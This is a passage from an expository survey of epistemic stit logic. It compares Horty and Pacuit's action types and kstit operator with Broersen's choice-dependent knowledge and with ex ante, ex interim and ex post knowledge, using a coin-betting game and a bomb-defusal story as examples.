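The two functions must be inverses at any given moment. Executing a token's label at the same moment gives that same token, and taking the label of an executed type gives the original type. So each type available at a moment corresponds to exactly one token at that moment, though the same type can have different tokens at different moments.

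The new operator, kstit, uses the labels:

[i kstit]φ is true at m/h when φ is true at every index m′/h″ such that ~ links m/h to some index at m′ and agent i performs the same action type at m′/h″ as at m/h.

The formula [i kstit]φ is true when, at every moment the agent cannot rule out, performing the type of action it is now performing would leave open only histories on which φ is true. Ability with knowledge is then ◇[i kstit]φ, which means that the agent can perform some type of action that it knows guarantees φ.

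In the open game, suppose the coin is heads up and the bettor bets on heads, so he is at m1/h1. The only moment he can't rule out is m1. Betting on heads there leads to h1, where W is true, so [i kstit]W is true at m1/h1. The formula is false at m1/h2, since betting on tails at m1 loses. But one successful type is enough for ability, so ◇[i kstit]W is true at both indices. When the coin is tails up, "bet on tails" succeeds in the same way at m2.

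In the hidden game, he cannot rule out either moment. Betting on heads leads to h1 at m1, where he wins, and to h3 at m2, where he loses. Betting on tails leads to h2 at m1, where he loses, and to h4 at m2, where he wins. Neither bet wins at both moments, so [i kstit]W is false at all four indices, and so is ◇[i kstit]W.

Each of the formulas considered so far has the same truth value at all four indices of a game:

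| Formula | Open game | Hidden game |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[i stit]W (one of his choices would win) | true | true |
| K◇[i stit]W (he knows that one of them would) | true | true |
| ◇K[i stit]W (he has a choice he would know to win) | false | false |
| ◇[i kstit]W (he can perform a type he knows to win) | true | false |

The calculation for the deck of cards is similar. Let the types be "take the top card", "take the second card" and so on. The player cannot tell apart 52 moments, one for each position of the queen of diamonds. Each type picks out the queen at exactly one of these moments, so the player is not able to pick the queen in the kstit sense.

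This also explains why a relation between states causes less trouble in ATL. The models in the EASSS slides give each agent one set of choices for the whole system, so the same choice recurs from state to state and in effect serves as an action type. The usual account of ability under uncertainty in ATL is close to Horty and Pacuit's: the agent must have an available type of action that it knows will guarantee the result. In stit theory, the right formula for this ability is still in dispute. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* contrasts ◇[i kstit]φ with Jan Broersen's proposal, ◇K[i stit]φ, which can express this ability only if knowledge may vary with the choice.

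### Having the same types available

The kstit clause gives sensible results only if the agent has the same action types available at all the moments it cannot tell apart. Duijf and colleagues call this requirement uniformity of available action types.

To see why, suppose the rules of the hidden game change so that when the coin is tails up, the bettor may bet on tails or pass, but may not bet on heads. He still cannot tell m1 from m2. At m1/h1 he bets on heads and wins. He performs that action type at no index of m2, so the clause holds trivially there, and [i kstit]W is true at m1/h1. He therefore counts as able to win knowingly, although he has no idea which side of the coin is up. But if he knows which bets he is allowed to make, he can tell the two moments apart, because he can bet on heads at only one of them. Uniformity excludes such cases by not allowing ~ to link moments where his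 options differ.

The requirement has a drawback, since people sometimes don't know what their options are. Game theorists model such people with games of incomplete information, in which players may be unsure about the rules. Duijf and colleagues doubt that the kstit account extends to those games. However, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen found that nearly all the accounts they reviewed include some version of the requirement.

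A more technical complaint comes from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. They say that no finite set of axioms can express uniformity, because the logic can refer to the performance of a type only by having a separate constant for each type. Duijf and colleagues later showed that an axiom schema can characterise it when knowledge is moment-determinate. The following schema does so without naming any types:

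◇[i kstit]φ → K◇[i stit]φ

Suppose the same types are available at every moment the agent cannot rule out. Then if one type guarantees φ at all of these moments, the agent has a choice at each of them that guarantees φ. If uniformity fails, some type is available at a moment m but not at a moment m′ that the agent cannot tell from m. Let φ be true exactly where the agent performs that type. Then ◇[i kstit]φ is true at m, but no choice at m′ guarantees φ, so K◇[i stit]φ is false at m. This answers the complaint about expressing uniformity, but a schema for one condition is not yet a complete set of axioms for a logic with action types.

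### What the agent knows about its own action

The most serious objection is that an agent whose knowledge is moment-determinate knows nothing about what it is doing. In stit theory, the histories through a moment differ partly in what the agent does there, so an agent that cannot rule out any of these histories cannot rule out any of its available actions. If Kφ implies □φ, the bettor can know that he is betting on heads only if he has no other option. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen observe that in a version of the hidden game where he can also refrain from betting, he cannot tell whether he is betting on heads, betting on tails or not betting. Duijf and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for rejecting the condition.

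Horty and Pacuit can reply that kstit, not K, represents what an agent knows about its action. They use K for the information available to the agent apart from its current action, and kstit for what it knows once that action is included. Let B be "he bets on heads". At m1/h1 in the hidden game, KB is false, because ~ links this index to others where he bets on tails. But [i kstit]B is true, because B is true wherever he performs the action type "bet on heads". This correctly implies that he knows he is betting on heads but not that he will win.

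Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think that kstit gives agents too much knowledge, because an agent always knows, in the kstit sense, which type of action it is performing. They want to allow for someone who faces the detonators of two bombs, cannot tell them apart, and disables one without knowing which. An agent that always knows what it is doing could never offer such ignorance as an excuse.

Careful labelling can handle the detonator case. Suppose one detonator is on the left and the other on the right, and the agent cannot tell which belongs to which bomb. If the action types are "disable the left one" and "disable the right one", he knows that he is disabling the left one without knowing which bomb it belongs to. The objection is harder to answer when someone presses a key absent-mindedly and could not say which key it was. Relabelling won't help, because under kstit that person counts as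 knowing the action by whatever label it has.

If kstit expresses knowledge, the reply also allows choice-dependent knowledge. At m1/h1 the bettor knows in the kstit sense that he is betting on heads, but he could bet on tails instead, in which case he would not know that he is betting on heads. So [i kstit]B ∧ ◇¬[i kstit]B is true. On this reading, the condition of settled knowledge limits only the information he has going into the bet. Duijf and colleagues also prove that one can translate these models into models without action types, in which K itself varies with the choice. To avoid choice-dependent knowledge, a defender of the view would have to deny that kstit expresses knowledge, and would then have no answer to the objection that the bettor does not know how he is betting.

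## The view that knowledge varies with the choice

Horty and Pacuit need two operators, K for what the bettor knows whichever way he bets and kstit for what he knows given his bet. In a series of papers from 2008 onwards, Jan Broersen used only K. He allowed ~ to separate two indices at the same moment, so that K could include what an agent knows about its own action. In *Doing Without Action Types*, Broersen, Hein Duijf, Alexandra Kuncová and Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca argue that this is enough to express ability with knowledge, without action types or kstit.

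This view drops the condition of settled knowledge because, under that condition, the bettor can't know which bet he is placing. It doesn't impose the opposite condition, so the relation ~ may still link different choices at the same moment when the agent doesn't know which of them it is making.

Duijf and colleagues also dispute Horty and Pacuit's reason for rejecting ◇K[i stit]φ as the formula for ability with knowledge. In Horty and Pacuit's model of the game where the bettor can see the coin, the formula is false only because ~ links his two bets. Duijf and colleagues think the mistake is in that model rather than in the formula.

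### Doing something knowingly or unknowingly

In Broersen's sense, an agent i knowingly does φ when K[i stit]φ is true, which means that i's choice guarantees φ at every index i cannot rule out. The agent unknowingly does φ when its choice guarantees φ but it does not know this, which is written [i stit]φ ∧ ¬K[i stit]φ.

Broersen gives the example of sending an email. The sender brings about many things she is unaware of, and Broersen thinks that people do far more unknowingly than knowingly. Suppose the mail system never fails and the recipient has set up an automatic reply that the sender doesn't know about. Let m be the actual moment, and let m′ be a moment that she cannot tell apart from m but at which no automatic reply is set up. The relation links her sending the email at m to her sending it at m′, and her not sending it at m to her not sending it at m′.

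At both moments, her choice to send the email guarantees that it goes out, so she sends it knowingly. The choice guarantees an automatic reply only at m, so at m she triggers the reply unknowingly. Under the condition of settled knowledge, she would not send the email knowingly either, because ~ would also link cases where she sends it to cases where she doesn't.

The definition inherits the idealisations of S5. If the sender does not know she is triggering a reply, then by negative introspection she knows that she does not know it. This is implausible if she has never heard of automatic replies. The Chellas operator also applies to whatever is already settled, so she counts as knowingly doing anything she knows to be settled.

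One can exclude such cases by adding that φ could have been false, and Duijf and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so. Suppose that a guard turns the key in a door, and that for all he knows the bolt has already jammed shut, in which case the door will be locked whatever he does. Let D be "the door will be locked". K[i stit]D is true whether or not the bolt has jammed. The possible additions are:

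- ◇¬D: the door could in fact have stayed unlocked. This is true only if the bolt has not jammed.
- K◇¬D: the guard knows that it could have. This is false either way, since he cannot rule out a jam.
- ¬K□D: for all he knows, it could have. This is true either way.

The last version counts a needless precaution as something the guard knowingly does, while K◇¬D requires him to know that the outcome depends on him.

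### Replacing the labels with a new relation

Duijf and colleagues then show how to turn one of Horty and Pacuit's models, in which each choice has an action type as its label, into a model without types:

1. Keep the moments, histories and choices, and the truth values of all sentences that contain neither K nor kstit.
2. Replace ~ with a new relation, ~′. It links m/h to m′/h′ exactly when ~ linked them and the agent performs the same action type at both.
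3. Remove the action types and the label and execution functions.

The new relation is also an equivalence relation, since ~ and having the same label are both equivalence relations. It only divides each set of indices linked by ~ into smaller sets, one for each type of action the agent performs at those indices.

In the open game, where the bettor sees the coin, ~ linked the two bets at each moment. Those bets are of different types, so ~′ links each index only to itself. In the hidden game, ~ linked all four indices, but ~′ links two indices exactly when he makes the same bet at both. As before, W is "the bettor wins".

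| Index | Bet and result | Open: linked to | Open: K[i stit]W | Hidden: linked to | Hidden: K[i stit]W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1/h1 | heads, wins | itself | true | itself, m2/h3 | false |
| m1/h2 | tails, loses | itself | false | itself, m2/h4 | false |
| m2/h3 | heads, loses | itself | false | itself, m1/h1 | false |
| m2/h4 | tails, wins | itself | true | itself, m1/h2 | false |

In the open game, one bet at each moment makes K[i stit]W true, so ◇K[i stit]W is true at all four indices. In the hidden game, ~′ links each winning bet to a losing one, so K[i stit]W is false everywhere, and so is ◇K[i stit]W. The formula that Horty and Pacuit rejected now gives the right answer in both games.

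The bettor also knows which bet he is placing. If B stands for "he bets on heads", KB is true at m1/h1 in the hidden game and false at m1/h2, so this knowledge is choice-dependent. His knowledge of the coin does not depend on his choice, because ~′ links each bet at m1 to the same bet at m2. He therefore learns which bet he is placing by placing it, but learns nothing about the coin. This answers the worry that betting would be a way of finding out how the coin lies if knowledge varied with the choice.

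### The correspondence theorem

The two games are instances of a general result, Theorem 5.3 in *Doing Without Action Types*. Take any labelled model that satisfies the condition of settled knowledge, and in which the agent has the same action types available at all the moments it cannot tell apart. Let φ be any sentence that contains neither K nor kstit. Then at every index:

1. [i kstit]φ is true in the labelled model if and only if K[i stit]φ is true in the translated model.
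2. Kφ is true in the labelled model if and only if K□φ is true in the translated model.

By clause 1, Horty and Pacuit's formula for ability, ◇[i kstit]φ, becomes ◇K[i stit]φ. By clause 2, an agent knows φ in the labelled model, in their sense of K, exactly when it knows in the translated model that φ is settled.

The proof relies throughout on φ having the same truth value at each index in both models, which holds because the translation changes only the relation.

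For clause 1, suppose [i kstit]φ is true at m/h in the labelled model. Let m′/h′ be any index that ~′ links to m/h, and let h″ be any history in the same choice at m′ as h′. The agent performs the same type at m′/h′ as at m/h, and a label belongs to a whole choice, so the agent also performs that type at m′/h″. By the definition of kstit, φ is true at m′/h″. Since h″ was arbitrary, [i stit]φ is true at m′/h′, and since m′/h′ was arbitrary, K[i stit]φ is true at m/h. This direction requires neither of the two conditions.

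Conversely, suppose that K[i stit]φ is true at m/h in the translated model. Let m′ be a moment the agent could not rule out in the labelled model, and let m′/h″ be an index where the agent performs the same type as at m/h. By settled knowledge, ~ links m/h to every index at m′, including m′/h″. The types match, so ~′ also links m/h to m′/h″. So [i stit]φ is true at m′/h″, and therefore φ is too, as [i kstit]φ requires.

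For clause 2, suppose that Kφ is true at m/h in the labelled model, and that ~′ links m/h to m′/h′. Then ~ links them too, and by settled knowledge it links m/h to every index at m′. So φ is true at all of these indices, □φ is true at m′/h′, and K□φ is true at m/h in the translated model.

Only the last direction uses both conditions. Suppose K□φ is true at m/h in the translated model, and ~ links m/h to m′/h′. Because the same types are available at both moments, there is an index m′/h″ where the agent performs the same type as at m/h. By settled knowledge, ~ links m/h to m′/h″, so ~′ does too. Hence □φ is true at m′/h″, and φ is true at every index at m′, including m′/h′. Therefore Kφ is true at m/h in the labelled model.

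Two variations on the coin game show that both conditions are necessary. In the first, ~ links the two winning indices, m1/h1 and m2/h4, to each other and the two losing indices to each other. The bettor then knows whether he will win, but not how he is betting or how the coin lies. This violates settled knowledge. [i kstit]W is false at m1/h1 because he cannot rule out m2, where betting on heads loses. But the translation removes the link between the two winning indices, since the bets are of different types, and K[i stit]W becomes true at m1/h1. In the translated model he can combine his knowledge that he will win with his knowledge that he is betting on heads, and work out that the coin is heads up. The kstit clause does not use his knowledge that he will win.

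In the hidden game with the changed rules, he may not bet on heads when the coin is tails up. Clause 1 still holds, but clause 2 fails. When he bets on heads at m1/h1, there is no bet on heads at m2 for ~′ to link it to, so he knows in the translated model that the coin is heads up, which he did not know in the labelled model. Here he learns how the coin lies by betting on heads, so the answer to the worry about deliberation depends on his having the same types available at both moments.

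### What the theorem leaves open

Duijf and colleagues restrict φ to sentences without knowledge operators for simplicity, and are confident that a more general result holds. The theorem as stated fails without the restriction, because K means something different in the two models. In the labelled hidden game, KB is false at every index, so [i kstit]¬KB is true at m1/h1. In the translated game, KB is true at m1/h1, so K[i stit]¬KB is false there. The same proof works if we also translate the operators inside φ, replacing K with K□ and [i kstit] with K[i stit] from the innermost outwards. The proof requires only that a sentence and its translation have the same truth value at each index.

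The theorem turns labelled models into models without labels, but it is less clear whether every suitable model without labels can be turned back into a labelled one. The translated models satisfy two conditions. The first is the own-action condition, by which an agent knows nothing about the present course of events beyond what it knows its own choice guarantees. The second is a related condition on what the agent can know to be possible. Duijf and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that kstit can reproduce their analysis of ability in every model that satisfies both conditions.

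A proof could not simply reverse the translation. Suppose someone absent-mindedly presses one of two keys, "a" or "b", at a moment m, and does not know which. If m is the only moment she cannot rule out, ~ links both of its indices, and the model has both properties. If she types an "a", she does so unknowingly, and she has no choice that she would know to produce an "a". But under Horty and Pacuit's rules, each choice at a moment has its own type. If we label this tree without otherwise changing it, pressing "a" has a type that always produces an "a", so under kstit she is able to produce one knowingly.

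Representing her ignorance with kstit requires changing the tree, for example by adding a second moment at which the two types have the opposite effects. That may be enough for the conjecture, which concerns ability and doesn't obviously require the tree to stay the same. But it treats her inattention as ignorance of what the keys do, whereas without labels one can represent the inattention directly.

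The third limitation is the assumption that the agent has the same types available at all moments it cannot tell apart. Duijf and colleagues allow models that violate this assumption, but are unsure whether ◇K[i stit]φ still expresses ability in those models. The changed hidden game suggests that it does not, because when the coin is heads up, the formula wrongly counts the bettor as able to win, as kstit did.

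They also expect the result to hold in ATEL, the logic of knowledge and ability in systems of states, but they prove it only for stit models.

### Herzig and Troquard's system

*Knowing How to Play* (Herzig and Troquard 2006) linked indices by the kind of action performed at them before Horty and Pacuit introduced their labels. Its relation, called uniform choice, links two indices when the agent cannot tell their moments apart and makes the same type of choice at both. The operator Kstit, despite its name, works like Broersen's K. Kstit φ is true at an index when φ is true at every index that the relation links to it. The relation must also link all the histories within a single choice, so the agent never knows more about the present course of events than its choice guarantees.

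They then define what an agent knows before choosing as □Kstit φ, meaning that whatever it chose, it would know that its choice guaranteed φ. In their example, Mary knows that the light is on, that the switch works, and that only she controls it. She does not yet know whether the light will be on at the next moment. She knows this once she chooses whether to flip the switch, even before she moves.

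Herzig and Troquard wanted to correct how ATEL handles cases like the blind agent at the light switch. In their system, the agent has no choice that it would know results in light.

They add a second agent, who can see the light but cannot reach the switch, and assume that the two share what they know. For a group, the relation links only those indices that every member's own relation links. The blind agent knows which choice it is making but cannot tell the two moments apart, while the second agent can tell the moments apart but does not know which choice the blind agent is making. Together they can distinguish all four indices, so they have a joint choice that they know will result in light. Two blind agents, each with a switch, gain nothing by sharing what they know if the light is on only when both switches are in the same position.

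An agent can also gain the missing knowledge by acting. If the blind agent can tell by touching the bulb whether it is on, it can then flip the switch only if the bulb is off. The agent knows that this plan will give light, though it does not know this of any single choice. Herzig and Troquard call such a plan uniform because it prescribes the same type of choice at moments the agent cannot tell apart.

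### Whether action types are dispensable

An obvious reply to *Doing Without Action Types* is that the translation deletes the labels only after using them to determine which indices ~′ links. In the hidden game, someone who starts with just the tree and the fact that the bettor can't see the coin could link the two bets on heads, as the translation does. But they could also link the two winning bets to each other and the two losing bets to each other. Both relations satisfy the own-action condition and the other special condition on translated models, but under the second, the bettor could knowingly win without seeing the coin. The natural way to explain why the second relation is wrong is to say that {h1} and {h3} are the same kind of bet.

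Labels are open to the same objection. The definition of a labelled model allows {h1} and {h4} to be labelled "bet correctly" and {h2} and {h3} "bet wrongly". With those labels, he also counts as able to win under kstit without seeing the coin. Duijf and colleagues argue that labels give only an "illusion of informativeness" until someone explains why two actions should share one. Their theorem suggests part of an explanation: a type is available to an agent only if the agent can knowingly perform an action of that type. In the hidden game he can't knowingly bet correctly, so the type "bet correctly" is not available to him.

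That explanation starts from what the agent knows about its action, which reverses the order of Horty and Pacuit's account. It is not circular if there is independent evidence of such knowledge, and often there is. Without looking at the coin, the bettor can say which side he named but not whether he has won. The modeller still needs this evidence, and the theorem does not supply it. The theorem shows that once we know which indices the agent can tell apart, neither the model nor the definition of ability needs to include action types. But to find out which indices those are, we may still have to ask what kind of action the agent takes itself to be performing.

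Herzig and Troquard illustrate both points. They put no labels in their models, but they explain their relation in terms of action types. For them, two actions are of the same type if the bodily movement is the same, so turning a light on and turning it off with the same switch are one type. They deliberately leave this notion intuitive.

Types are convenient for someone building a model, who can describe what the bettor sees separately from the kinds of bet there are, and change the hidden game into the open one by altering only ~. But everyday types often don't behave as the theory requires. Duijf and colleagues give the example of opening a window, which is one of Horty and Pacuit's own examples of an action type. If the window is unlocked, a person can open it, but if she doesn't know that it is unlocked, she can't tell a moment at which this type is available from one at which it is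 not. One could use a narrower type, such as pushing on the frame, but it is hard to say in general which types are basic enough.

The logic is also simpler without types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that kstit satisfies the S5 principles only if the underlying relation holds between moments, whereas K[i stit] combines two operators that each satisfy S5 without that condition. Duijf and colleagues give a finite and complete set of axioms for their logic, for any finite number of agents but without tenses. The axioms are the usual ones for stit and the S5 axioms for each agent's K, with no further axiom connecting knowledge to choice.

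They expect doing without types to have a further advantage when groups act, because one can then use the existing stit account of group choice with any of several standard notions of group knowledge, though they leave the details to later work. An account with types must first decide what a group's basic action types are, and they think that work on group ability has mostly assumed, without argument, that these are just combinations of the members' individual types.

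## The view that an agent has different knowledge before, during and after a choice

Suppose that in the coin game one player now lays the coin under her hand at the same time as the bettor names a side. Before he speaks, he knows the rules. In naming heads, he also comes to know that he is betting on heads, and when the other player lifts her hand, he finds out whether he has won. Horty and Pacuit are right that K does not vary with his choice if it stands for what he knows whichever side he names, but Broersen is right that it does vary if it stands for what he knows in naming heads. Some logicians therefore model both kinds of knowledge, and add a third for what the players know once they see the result.

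### Three stages of a decision

The distinction comes from game theory:

- Ex ante knowledge is what an agent knows regardless of which option it takes.
- Ex interim knowledge is what it knows given its own choice, before it learns what the others are choosing at the same time.
- Ex post knowledge is what it knows after everyone's choices have come to light.

In a stit model, the agent is already making its choice at the index where we assess its knowledge. The names still suggest a sequence in time, and people often describe ex ante knowledge as what the players know before they choose. In the model, the bettor's ex ante knowledge is the part of his knowledge at that index that he would also have had if he had named the other side.

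The game theorists Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze assumed in 2008 that nobody has private knowledge ex ante (before choosing), and that everyone learns everything ex post (after choosing). Ramírez Abarca and Broersen weaken both assumptions. They let one agent know more than another ex ante, and they expect agents to learn ex post only what follows from the choices that become known. They would express Aumann and Drèze's version of ex ante knowledge by replacing the knowledge operator K with an operator for common knowledge, which means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on.

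### Narrowing one relation twice

In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) extended stit logic with operators for knowledge before, during and after a choice. They wanted to analyse how people attribute responsibility to themselves and others, and the emotions that go with it, such as guilt, pride and moral disapproval. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe the system as starting with a relation for ex ante knowledge and narrowing it twice.

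In the new coin game, four histories pass through the moment when the players act. The coin lies heads up on h1 and h2, and tails up on h3 and h4. The bettor names heads on h1 and h3, and tails on h2 and h4.

1. Let the ex ante relation link all four indices. On h1 the bettor then knows that he will name a side, but not which one.
2. The ex interim relation keeps only the links between indices where he performs the same type of action. It links h1 to h3, and h2 to h4. On h1 he now knows that he is betting on heads, but not that he will win.
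3. The ex post relation keeps only the links between indices where both players perform the same types of action. It links each index only to itself, so on h1 he knows that he has won.

Each step can only remove links, which leaves the agent no more indices to rule out than before. So whatever it knows at one stage, it also knows at the next.

The step from ex ante to ex interim is the same step that turned Horty and Pacuit's labelled models into models without labels. So if the starting relation satisfies the condition of settled knowledge, the ex ante operator behaves like their K, and the ex interim operator behaves like Broersen's.

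But Lorini, Longin and Mayor do not require the starting relation to satisfy that condition. It could link each index only to itself, in which case the bettor would know "ex ante" on h1 that he is betting on heads, but would not know it on h2. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to this kind of case, in which agents can lose ex ante knowledge by choosing differently. They note that the system's designers did not intend agents to regard all their options as possible ex ante, and they think this is why ex ante knowledge can depend on the choice.

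One could defend the system by taking "ex ante" to mean "earlier". If the traveller decided at breakfast to go left, and knows at the fork that she will, her knowledge comes before her choice and still depends on it. But an operator that includes such knowledge is of little use for advising her at the fork, because that knowledge varies with the options she is comparing.

### Defining all three stages from one relation

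Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give each agent a single relation ~ on indices and define the stages by combining operators. In their models time moves in steps, so each moment has one immediately before it, and one immediately after it on each history. They build on a version of stit that Broersen designed on the assumption that an action takes effect at the next moment rather than instantly. They add three pieces of notation:

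- Xφ is true at m/h when φ is true at the next moment on h.
- Yφ is true at m/h when φ is true at the last moment on h, the one just before m.
- Ags stands for all the agents together, and [Ags stit]φ is true when their simultaneous choices jointly guarantee φ.

The joint choice consists of the histories that lie in every agent's current choice. Lorini (2013) uses the same definition in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*. On h1, neither player alone guarantees that the bettor wins, but the two together do.

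| Stage | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | □K□Xφ | Whatever the agent chose, it would know that φ will be true next whatever anyone chooses |
| Ex interim | K[i stit]Xφ | The agent knows that its own choice guarantees φ next |
| Ex post | XKY[Ags stit]Xφ | At the next moment, the agent knows that everyone's choices together guaranteed φ |

The ex ante formula begins with □, so ex ante knowledge is moment-determinate, as Horty and Pacuit require, without any condition on ~. The ex interim formula is Broersen's formula for knowingly doing something, applied to effects at the next moment. Its truth can vary with the agent's choice.

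The second □ in the ex ante formula matters when an agent is unsure what its options are. In the version of the hidden game where the bettor may not bet on heads if the coin is tails up, he may pass instead. Suppose the coin is heads up, so he has to name a side. Whichever side he names, he knows that he is naming one, so □KXφ is true for φ = "he has named a side". But if he names tails, he cannot rule out that the coin is tails up and that he could have passed. He therefore does not know that naming a side was unavoidable, so □K□Xφ is false. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen observe that the second □ becomes redundant if ◇Kφ → K◇φ holds for every φ, a condition that excludes cases like this one.

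The ex post formula looks longer than necessary, and Hein Duijf suggested the simpler XKφ in his 2018 doctoral thesis. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) considers XKφ too broad, because by the next moment the agent is making another choice, and K already includes what the agent knows through making that choice. The longer formula excludes this knowledge, because the earlier joint choice could not guarantee how anyone would choose next.

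Neither formula requires the agent to learn anything about the others' choices. If the other player never lifts her hand, the relation at the next moment can still link the history where the bettor wins to the one where he loses, in which case he does not know ex post that he has won. In Lorini, Longin and Mayor's system he always knows this, provided he knew the rules, because their definition of the ex post relation includes the disclosure of everyone's actions.

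### The bomb squad

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate the stages with a story inspired by a *Mission: Impossible* film. Terrorists have planted two bombs, each with its own detonator. Ethan goes after the detonators and tries to activate the fail-safe in each. Luther and Benji then each have to cut either the red or the green wire on their own bomb, at the same time and without working radios. If a bomb's fail-safe is active, cutting its red wire is safe and cutting its green wire sets it off. If its fail-safe is inactive, the reverse is true. But if Ethan has activated neither fail-safe, both bombs go off whichever wires Luther and Benji cut.

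In Ramírez Abarca's model, the choices lead to these results:

| Fail-safes activated | Both cut red | Luther red, Benji green | Luther green, Benji red | Both cut green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | safe | Benji's bomb explodes | Luther's bomb explodes | both explode |
| Luther's only | Benji's bomb explodes | safe | both explode | Luther's bomb explodes |
| Benji's only | Luther's bomb explodes | both explode | safe | Benji's bomb explodes |
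| Neither | both explode | both explode | both explode | both explode |

Ethan activates only the fail-safe for Benji's bomb. Luther and Benji both cut red, and Luther's bomb explodes. The story has two versions. In the honest version, neither Luther nor Benji knows what Ethan managed to do, and each cuts red because that gives the better odds. In the traitor version, Luther has found out what Ethan did and cuts red because he secretly works for the terrorists. In both versions, Luther knows which wire he is cutting.

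Let E be "Luther's bomb has exploded", and let K stand for Luther's knowledge. When he cuts the wire, [Luther stit]XE is true in both versions, since with only Benji's fail-safe active, cutting red sets off Luther's bomb whatever Benji does. In the honest version, K[Luther stit]XE is false because, for all Luther knows, Ethan has activated both fail-safes, in which case cutting red would not set off his bomb. In the traitor version, K[Luther stit]XE is true because Luther is unsure only about Benji's choice, which makes no difference to E. But □K□XE is still false, because Luther's bomb would not explode if he cut green. He therefore knows ex interim, but not ex ante, that his bomb will explode.

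Luther's ex post knowledge depends on what evidence survives the explosion. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen stipulate that the blast is too powerful for anyone to tell which bomb caused it. In the honest version, Luther knows that at least one bomb has exploded, but he cannot rule out that Ethan activated both fail-safes and Benji cut green, in which case only Benji's bomb exploded. In the traitor version, Ramírez Abarca assumes that Benji's choice becomes known and that Luther ends up knowing everything that happened.

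| What Luther knows | Honest: ex ante | Honest: ex interim | Honest: ex post | Traitor: ex ante | Traitor: ex interim | Traitor: ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benji's fail-safe was active | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Luther's bomb explodes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least one bomb explodes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Benji's bomb does not explode | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

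The formulas are about the next moment, so a fact about the present, such as a fail-safe being active, has to be written with XY. The resulting formula means that at the next moment, it will be true that the fail-safe was active at the moment before.

In both versions, Benji still does not know that Luther's cut set off a bomb. Even if he learns what everyone chose, including that Luther cut the red wire, he does not learn whether the fail-safe on Luther's bomb was active.

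Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also use the stages to define know-how. An agent knows how to bring about φ when □K◇K[i stit]Xφ is true, which means that, whatever it chose, it would know that it had a choice by which it would knowingly guarantee φ. In the traitor version, Luther knows how to set off his bomb. He also knows how to keep it from exploding, by cutting green. He does not know how to save the facility by himself, because that depends on Benji cutting red. In the honest version, he doesn't know how to do any of these things.

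### How knowledge carries over

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that knowledge at each stage carries over to the next:

- □K□Xφ → K[i stit]Xφ
- K[i stit]Xφ → XKY[Ags stit]Xφ

For the first formula, suppose the agent knows φ ex ante. Then K□Xφ is true on the actual history, because it is true on every history. At every index the agent cannot rule out, φ will be true next whatever anyone chooses, so the agent's choice at that index guarantees it. Therefore K[i stit]Xφ is true.

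The second formula requires a condition on memory called "no forget". Under this condition, if an agent cannot tell two indices apart, it could not tell apart the indices just before them on the same two histories. Suppose the agent knows ex interim that φ will be true next. Then at every index it cannot rule out, its own choice guarantees φ, so everyone's choices together guarantee φ too. If the agent cannot rule out an index at the next moment, then by "no forget" it could not rule out the index just before it either. Everyone's choices guaranteed φ at that earlier index, so the agent knows at the next moment that they did.

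The reverse implications fail. In the traitor version, Luther knows ex interim but not ex ante that his bomb will explode. In the honest version, he knows ex post but not ex interim that some bomb has exploded.

Agents can also discover afterwards what they did. Suppose that in the honest version Luther cut green, Benji cut red, and nothing exploded. If Luther cuts green, an explosion is avoided only when Ethan has activated Benji's fail-safe and not Luther's. Luther could therefore work out what Ethan had done, and that his own cut had guaranteed that his bomb would not explode. He did not know this while he was cutting. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen say that such discoveries are impossible in Lorini, Longin and Mayor's system, because an agent who knows ex post that it saw to it that φ must already have known this ex interim. They attribute this to the system's treatment of actions as taking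 effect instantly, which leaves no later moment at which to find out.

### Knowing more than one's own choice guarantees

How much can an agent know while it is choosing? One answer is the own-action condition, which some of these systems satisfy and others do not:

Kφ → K[i stit]φ

The condition is that if the agent knows something, it also knows that its own choice guarantees it. The converse always holds, since what a choice guarantees is true, so under this condition knowing something and knowingly doing it are equivalent. When ~ is an equivalence relation, the condition means that ~ links any two indices at the same moment that lie in the same choice of the agent. This is weaker than the condition of settled knowledge, which also links indices in different choices. The bettor can know that he is betting on heads, but he cannot distinguish between two histories on which he does so.

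The argument for the own-action condition is that agents who choose at the same time cannot know each other's choices, and the condition does exclude such knowledge. Suppose Luther knows that Benji's choice guarantees φ. By the condition, he knows that his own choice guarantees that Benji's choice guarantees φ. But the agents choose independently, so Luther's choice is compatible with each of Benji's options. Luther's choice can therefore guarantee that Benji's choice guarantees φ only if every one of those options guarantees φ, in which case φ is settled and would happen whatever Benji chose.

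People do seem to know some of what others are about to do. If Luther has worked with Benji for years and Benji always cuts the red wire, it is natural to say that Luther knows Benji will cut it this time. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen want to allow this, but they point out that the own-action condition rules it out, because Luther would then have to distinguish between histories within his own choice.

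Someone who accepts the condition could answer that Luther has good reason for his belief about what Benji will do, but does not know it. If Benji really could cut green, there is a similar situation in which he does, and Luther, relying on the same habits, is wrong about him. The traveller's belief that she is going left, which she forms by deciding, does not have this weakness. The two cases do differ in this way, but the reply rules out a great deal of what we ordinarily count as knowledge. By the same reasoning, nobody knows that a punctual colleague will be at work tomorrow, or anything else about the open future that their own present choice does not guarantee.

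The own-action condition applies even to an agent's own plans. The traveller may have planned which way she will leave the village further on, but at the first fork she cannot yet guarantee that she will go that way. Under the condition, she cannot know it at that point, however firm her plan is. Anyone who thinks people know what they will be doing this afternoon has a reason to reject the condition as a limit on all knowledge.

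The own-action condition is much more plausible as a limit on ex interim knowledge, which by definition leaves out what the others are choosing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do not impose the condition on K, but their formula for ex interim knowledge, K[i stit]Xφ, includes only what the agent's own choice guarantees. If the traitor Luther knows that Benji will cut red, then Luther knows that Benji's bomb will not explode. But he does not know this ex ante or ex interim, because whether it explodes depends on Benji. K can therefore include knowledge that an agent has while choosing but that is neither ex ante nor ex interim.

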